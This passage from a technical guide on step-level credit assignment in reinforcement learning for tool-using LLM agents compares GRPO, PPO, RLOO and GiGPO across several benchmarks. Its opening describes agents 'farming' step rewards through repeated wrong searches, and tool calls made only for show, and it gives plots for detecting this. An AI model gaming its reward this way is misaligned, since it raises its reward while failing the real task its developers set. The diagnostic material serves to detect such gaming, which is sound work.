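Some repetition is healthy. When the agent in the order exchange learns to go back after 90% of wrong searches instead of 60%, it opens the order 2.5 times per attempt instead of 1.7, and its success rate rises from 50% to 75%. If it then starts farming and makes the wrong search 90% of the time, it opens the order 5.3 times per attempt, and success falls to 47%. Its total reward still rises, from 1.25 to 1.53. The plots below are therefore most useful next to the success rate:

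1. The average step reward and the final reward, as separate curves, with success on held-out tasks. A step reward that rises while success falls is the pattern from the RSPO experiment.
2. The average step reward in failed attempts and in successful ones. If failures start to catch up, the reward is losing its connection to the task.
3. The number of times each attempt collects each bonus, including the highest counts. An average can hide a few attempts that have found a loop.
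4. The number of steps and tool calls per attempt, and the share of attempts that reach the step limit.
5. Repeated states and commands. In a fixed window of training, Liu and colleagues counted 1,011 identical states at step 50 and 1,167 at step 145 with GRPO, while RSPO's count fell from 917 to 623.
6. The spread of tool calls, measured by entropy on a scale from 0 (one tool only) to 1 (equal use). Ma and colleagues saw it fall steadily in their baseline. The 94.6% share of web searches corresponds to about 0.22 with three tools.
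7. The agent's success when a program blanks out its tool results. If success barely changes on tasks that require those results, the tool calls are probably for show.

When the first two plots show a problem, the developer should read the failed attempts with the highest step rewards. If they contain a loop, correcting the reward and restarting from a checkpoint from before the decline is safer than adding a penalty to an agent that has already learned to farm.

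## Testing whether finer credit improved the agent

An agent that doesn't farm its step rewards may still perform no better than one trained on the final reward alone. Testing this requires comparing training runs that differ only in how credit is assigned, but the runs can unintentionally differ in many other ways.

### Conditions for a fair test

1. The baseline uses only the final reward and gets as much tuning as the new method. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARLArena*, started with a basic GRPO agent on ALFWorld and added imitation of successful attempts, a penalty for malformed output and a penalty for drifting from the reference model. These changes raised success by 20.7, 7.3 and 18.1 points in turn, without any step-level credit.
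2. Both methods get the same number of environment calls and the same computation. A method whose branching costs as much as seven ordinary rollouts, for example, should compete against GRPO with seven times as many. The limit on steps also has to match. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, raised a software agent's limit from 10 to 40 tool calls, along with its context length, and its score after GRPO training rose from 3% to 22%.
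3. Each method trains with several random seeds. Comparing runs that share a seed removes some of the noise.
4. The test tasks play no part in training or in choosing the checkpoint. Picking the checkpoint that does best on the test tasks makes any method look better than it is.
5. The main measure is full success at the task. A partial score can rise just because the training reward pays for it.
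6. Results appear separately for short and long tasks. Training changes how many steps an agent takes, so the grouping should use a length fixed beforehand, such as the untrained agent's average on each task.

Zhang audited how 42 papers on credit assignment report their experiments:

| What the paper reports | Papers (of 42) |
|---|---|
| A matched baseline that credits whole attempts | 40 |
| An ablation of the credit method | 39 |
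| The same model, data and budget for both methods | 19 fully, 21 partly |
| A numerical figure for the extra computation | 21 |
| Repeated training runs | 10 |
| Repeated evaluation, but only one training run | 7 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Almost all of the 42 papers have a baseline, but fewer than half fully match the baseline's budget, and fewer than a quarter repeat the training. Nine of the ten papers that repeat it concern agents or multi-agent systems. The papers aren't a random sample, and a missing detail doesn't mean a method fails. The audit has no category for baseline tuning, held-out tasks or results by length.

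The largest gap in the testing may be trajectory length. According to Zhang, researchers have tested current methods on trajectories of 5 to 30 steps, far fewer than many software tasks take. His guide suggests methods for longer tasks partly because the methods' design seems suitable, which is much weaker evidence than a test at that length.

### The same attempts with different credit

Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (*Coverage, Not Targeting*, 2026) removed several of these differences by training every version of an agent on the same attempts. For each seed, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model attempted eight retail tasks from τ²-bench six times each. Every version started from this model and received a single policy update based on those 48 attempts. No version collected new data, so the versions couldn't differ in what they explored.

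The four versions used the attempts as follows:

- **Binary:** The reward is 1 for full success and 0 otherwise. Every step gets the attempt's GRPO advantage.
- **Uniform dense:** The reward reflects how much of the required change to the database the attempt completed. Every step gets the resulting advantage.
- **Progress-targeted:** The attempt has the same advantage as in the uniform dense version, but each step gets a share in proportion to how much it improved the database.
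- **Random-targeted:** The shares are the same as in the progress-targeted version, but they go to random steps.

The dense reward is a graded score for the whole attempt, so the uniform dense version is ordinary GRPO with partial credit. Only progress targeting and random targeting assign different credit to different steps. Random targeting is a control because it concentrates credit to the same degree but ignores where progress occurred. If knowing where progress occurred helps, progress targeting should do better.

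In rollout A of the order exchange, only the exchange request changes the database. With an advantage of +1 for the attempt, the steps would get:

| Step in A | Uniform | Progress-targeted | Random-targeted, on average | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer lookup | +1 | 0 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Open the order | +1 | 0 | +0.25 | 0 |
| Right search | +1 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.4 |
| Submit the request | +1 | +1 | +0.25 | 0 |

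After the update, each version attempted each held-out task four times. The main score is the percentage of database fields needing a change that were correct at the end, averaged over 19 tasks. Full success is measured over 20 tasks.

| Version | Share of fields correct | Full success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.522 | 36.7 |
| Binary | 0.484 | about 35 |
| Uniform dense | 0.563 | 40.3 |
| Progress-targeted | 0.510 | 34.0 |
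| Random-targeted | 0.513 | – |

The random-targeted score covers four seeds and the others cover five. On the same four seeds, progress targeting scored 0.499, so knowing where progress occurred gave no visible benefit.

The graded reward didn't need to be precise. With only three levels (0, 0.5 and 1), the uniform version still scored 0.560. The graded reward probably helped by reducing the number of dead groups, in which every reward is the same. Rewards varied in about 90% of groups with the graded reward and 65% with the binary one.

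These differences are small given only five seeds. Treating each seed as one observation, the 95% interval for uniform credit's lead over progress targeting is about −0.01 to +0.12. The interval for the binary version's change from the untrained model is −0.09 to +0.01, which is weak support for the paper's claim that the binary reward does harm. When Zhou and colleagues re-evaluated four of their trained models on the same tasks, the scores changed by −0.04 to +0.16. They therefore test competing versions together, so that shared changes in the test conditions cancel out.

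### Too little coverage or too much noise?

Zhou and colleagues attribute the result to the limits of what the checker can measure. In 98% of attempts, all the measurable progress came from a single step, usually the final write to the database. Success required 5 to 8 tool calls, most of which only looked up information. In every successful attempt, the order and product numbers in the final write came from earlier lookups. Progress targeting gives these lookups no credit, although the write is impossible without them.

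They measure this problem by dividing the number of steps whose correctness the checker reveals (k) by the number that success requires (C):

verifier information density = k / C

With one visible write and 5 to 8 required calls, the density is between 0.12 and 0.20. In an artificial 12-step task, targeted credit beat uniform credit only when the density exceeded about 0.81. Each required step in that task had one correct action that the agent had to learn from scratch, so leaving any required step without credit was bound to hurt performance.

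Random targeting gives every step an equal chance of getting the credit, so over many attempts each step's average credit is proportional to what it gets under uniform credit. Its main drawback is noise. Progress targeting never credits the lookups, however many attempts the agent makes. The two can look equally bad after one update and still diverge over hundreds of updates, because the noise averages out while the lookups still get no credit.

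A necessary step also doesn't always need credit. The customer lookup, for example, has an advantage of zero. The search has the largest advantage in rollout A, but progress targeting does not target it. The failure of progress targeting is therefore evidence against using database changes as a substitute for the advantage, but much weaker evidence against using a critic that could recognise the value of a good search.

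Zhou and colleagues tried adding information by concentrating credit on lookups known to be relevant to the task, but this still didn't beat uniform credit. However, the tests used four seeds and compared versions trained and evaluated in separate runs. A relevance label also doesn't measure how much a lookup improved the chance of success.

### Larger tests of the same idea

Stronger evidence comes from BFCL V3, a benchmark of tool-calling tasks whose checker examines the state after every user turn. The checker reveals about two of the five or six necessary calls. Over eight seeds with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, crediting only these visible steps lowered full success by 3.6 points compared with uniform credit, and crediting random steps lowered it by 3.4 points. With ToolACE-2-8B, a tool-calling model from the Llama family, crediting only the visible steps lowered full success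 by 4.8 points over 32 seeds (95% interval 3.3 to 6.3).

Those comparisons also change the total amount of credit. Uniform credit gives every step the full advantage, so a ten-step attempt gets ten times the total credit it would get if its steps shared one advantage. Zhou and colleagues separated the effect of the total from the effect of how credit is divided among steps in a 20-seed experiment with ToolACE. The table shows differences in full success, in percentage points.

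| Steps that share one advantage | Compared with sharing it among all steps | Compared with the full advantage at every step |
|---|---|---|
| One step | −4.8 | −8.1 |
| About three steps that the checker sees | −1.7 | −5.0 |
| About three random steps | −0.3 | −3.6 |
| All tool calls | +1.0 | −2.3 |
| All steps | 0 | −3.3 |

When the total credit was held equal, spreading it over more steps generally worked better, but crediting three random steps worked about as well as crediting all of them. This is consistent with the idea that random targeting adds noise without leaving out part of the task. The total also mattered, since dividing the advantage equally among all steps lowered performance by 3.3 points. Part of the deficit in the BFCL comparisons may therefore come from the amount of credit rather than which steps received it.

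One form of step-specific credit gives each step a share in proportion to the progress made from that step onward, so lookups get credit for the write that follows them. In a five-seed test with the Qwen model, this method had the highest success rate of eight versions, at 34.0%. It beat credit on visible steps by 4.5 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 8.7), but its 2.5-point lead over dividing credit equally among all steps could be due to chance.

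Neither kind of credit helped agents that rarely succeeded. On the retail tasks, the 14-billion-parameter model completed the necessary calls in about 70% of attempts. A 4-billion-parameter model did so in only 24%, and Zhou and colleagues found no difference between the methods with that model. Easier tasks or demonstrations are more likely to help an agent at that level than a new way of dividing the reward.

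### Denser rewards in text games and software

Wang and Ammanabrolu varied how often an agent receives a reward in TextWorld, a collection of text games about exploring rooms and handling objects. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 3,000 episodes with either PPO, which uses a critic, or RLOO, which doesn't. Before this training, the model succeeded 29% of the time.

| Average steps per reward | PPO (% success) | RLOO (% success) |
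|---|---|---|
| 10.2 (reward at the end) | 41 | 35 |
| 2.9 | 29 | 55 |
| 1.2 | 58 | 55 |

For RLOO, both denser rewards worked equally well. For PPO, the intermediate density removed the whole benefit of training, while the highest density gave the best result. The comparison doesn't include the variation between runs, so PPO's drop could be partly noise. The comparison still shows why developers need to retest a reward design before using it with a different algorithm.

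In its usual form, RLOO also gives every step of an attempt the same credit. Its improvement from 35% to 55% may therefore come from ranking attempts better, as in the retail experiment, without identifying more accurately which step helped.

The software results have the same explanation. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO on SWE-Gym, a set of real bug fixes and feature requests:

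| Training reward | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 4.0 |
| 1 if all tests pass, otherwise 0 | 4.2 |
| Tests written by a small code model (CodeRM-8B) | 7.2 |
| Tests written by GPT-4.1 | 9.3 |
| Share of the real tests passed | 22.0 |

Rewarding the agent for each test passed worked far better than rewarding only complete solutions. The score is the share of tests passed according to the setup, but a success rate according to the results. If the setup is right, the best reward exactly matched the evaluation metric, and the experiment doesn't show how many more issues the agent fully fixed. The evaluation also had only 25 tasks. The comparison with model-written tests is more informative because it suggests that real tests provide a much better signal than tests written by even a strong model.

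A separate comparison of algorithms on TextWorld gives some support for learned critics. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Task and model | Untrained | GRPO | RLOO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter task, 1.5B | 15 | 18 | 51 | 88 |
| Longer task, 1.5B | 1 | 2 | 0 | 59 |
| Shorter task, 7B | 65 | 79 | 97 | 98 |
| Longer task, 7B | 28 | 36 | 47 | 72 |

The shortest solutions take four steps in the shorter task and eight in the longer one. With the larger model, PPO led GRPO by 19 points on the shorter task and 36 on the longer one, as one would expect if step-level credit matters more when there are more steps. However, the longer task also has more rooms and objects. With the smaller model, dead groups could also explain the gap. At a 1% success rate, most of GRPO's groups would be dead, whereas PPO doesn't need attempts at the same task to have different results.

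### How much step credit adds to a tuned agent

In *ARLArena*, Wang and colleagues compared methods from the same starting point and tuned the settings for each one separately. They kept tuning until the success rate was steady over the last fifth of training. The agent was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had already been trained on successful attempts. The table shows success rates in percent, and the last column averages the three tasks.

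| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.4 | 57.7 | 83.9 | 68.0 |
| GiGPO | 81.1 | 56.6 | 82.7 | 73.4 |
| GSPO | 78.6 | 72.5 | 82.2 | 77.8 |
| GRPO without dead groups | 49.6 | 46.2 | 82.4 | 59.4 |
| GiGPO without dead groups | 60.6 | 76.8 | 86.2 | 74.5 |

GiGPO scored 18.7 points higher than GRPO on ALFWorld but slightly lower on the other two tasks. The gains of 7 to 11 points that Feng and colleagues found on WebShop did not reappear. GSPO computes advantages the same way as GRPO and changes only the clipping, yet its average gain was nearly twice GiGPO's.

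Agents trained with two looser forms of clipping learned quickly on ALFWorld, but their performance collapsed around training step 130, and they finished with success rates of 54.4% and 25.2%. Wang and colleagues conclude that changing the advantage improves results more steadily but less than changing the clipping. A developer whose training is unstable should therefore check the clipping before adding step-level credit.

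The last two rows of the table compare GRPO and GiGPO again, this time with dead groups replaced by new attempts. GiGPO leads by 11.0 points on ALFWorld, 30.7 on WebShop and 3.8 on Sokoban. Wang and colleagues attribute much of this lead to output format. Early in training, many groups fail because every attempt is malformed, but the agent can still learn from the format penalty in those groups. Replacing them removed that training signal, and GiGPO's more varied credit made up for the loss better than GRPO's did. The size of GiGPO's benefit therefore depends on the rest of the training recipe, even with the same model and tasks.

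Wang and colleagues' method, SAMPO, combines GiGPO's step-level credit with GSPO's clipping and replaces dead groups. It achieved the best results on both ALFWorld (92.7%) and Sokoban (88.9%). This suggests that step-level credit and stable updates can work together, but the comparison doesn't isolate how much the credit contributes.

### Why the results disagree

Papers describe several different changes as denser rewards or finer credit. They add different information, which accounts for much of the disagreement:

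| Change | What it adds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Graded final reward | How close each attempt came to success | Higher scores on retail and software tasks, with equal credit for every step |
| Same advantage, moved to the steps a checker sees | Which steps changed the environment | Lower success than uniform credit |
| Comparison at recurring states | What happened after other actions from the same state | A large gain on ALFWorld, with mixed results elsewhere |
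| Learned critic | Predictions based on other attempts | Higher success than GRPO on TextWorld |
| Known correct answer | Whether a search made the answer easier to predict | TRACE's gains of about 6 points over GRPO |

A negative result for one row isn't evidence against the others. The retail experiment shows that concentrating an agent's credit on visible writes can hurt its performance. The gains from critics and recurring states come from information that the retail checker didn't provide.

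Finer credit depends on information that some tasks don't provide. GiGPO, for example, needs states that recur. The baseline agent's performance also matters. In *ARLArena*, the agent trained with GRPO already solved 84% of the Sokoban puzzles, leaving less room for improvement than on ALFWorld. Model size may also change which reward works best. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen et al.) cites an analysis of tool-using agents in which smaller models did better with rewards introduced in stages, while larger ones learned faster from simpler dense rewards.

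Baseline runs can differ from each other by more than the effect under study. In the airline experiments by Modecrua and colleagues, two runs that used only the final reward finished 14 points apart. A 5-point improvement over a single baseline run is therefore hard to interpret, even if it appears on several benchmarks.

The benefit of finer credit is least certain for long tasks. Zhang expects precise credit to become a better use of computation as trajectories grow, and PPO's results on TextWorld fit that expectation. But those tasks allowed at most 24 steps, and a critic or judge that works over 24 steps may fail over 100. Zhang also notes that no paper systematically compares many rollouts with crude credit against fewer rollouts with precise credit, using the same total computation.

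### A practical comparison

A developer can separate most of these explanations by training four versions with the same budget:

1. The original final reward, with equal credit for every step.
2. A graded final reward, with equal credit for every step.
3. The graded reward with the new step-level credit.
4. The same step-level credit, randomly rearranged within each attempt.

If the second version accounts for the whole improvement, the agent needed a better measure of partial success, and step-level credit added nothing. If the third version beats the fourth, the placement of credit carries useful information. The third should also beat the second, because a method can choose steps better than chance and still lose more by concentrating credit on them than it gains. Scaling each version's credit by a constant to match total size helps rule out differences in update strength as the explanation.

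All four versions should first train on the same batch of attempts, so that comparing them after one update takes little compute. Each version should then train on attempts it generates itself, because better credit may help mainly by leading the agent to states it rarely reached before. The comparison after one update can't detect that benefit, or whether the agent later starts to farm the reward.

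The number of seeds needed depends on how large a difference matters. In the 32-seed ToolACE comparison, the difference between the two methods had a standard deviation of about 4.2 percentage points across seeds. With that much variation, detecting a true difference of 5 points 80% of the time takes about 8 paired seeds, and detecting 2 points takes about 36. Complete training runs will probably vary more than single updates, so these seed counts are probably too low for them.
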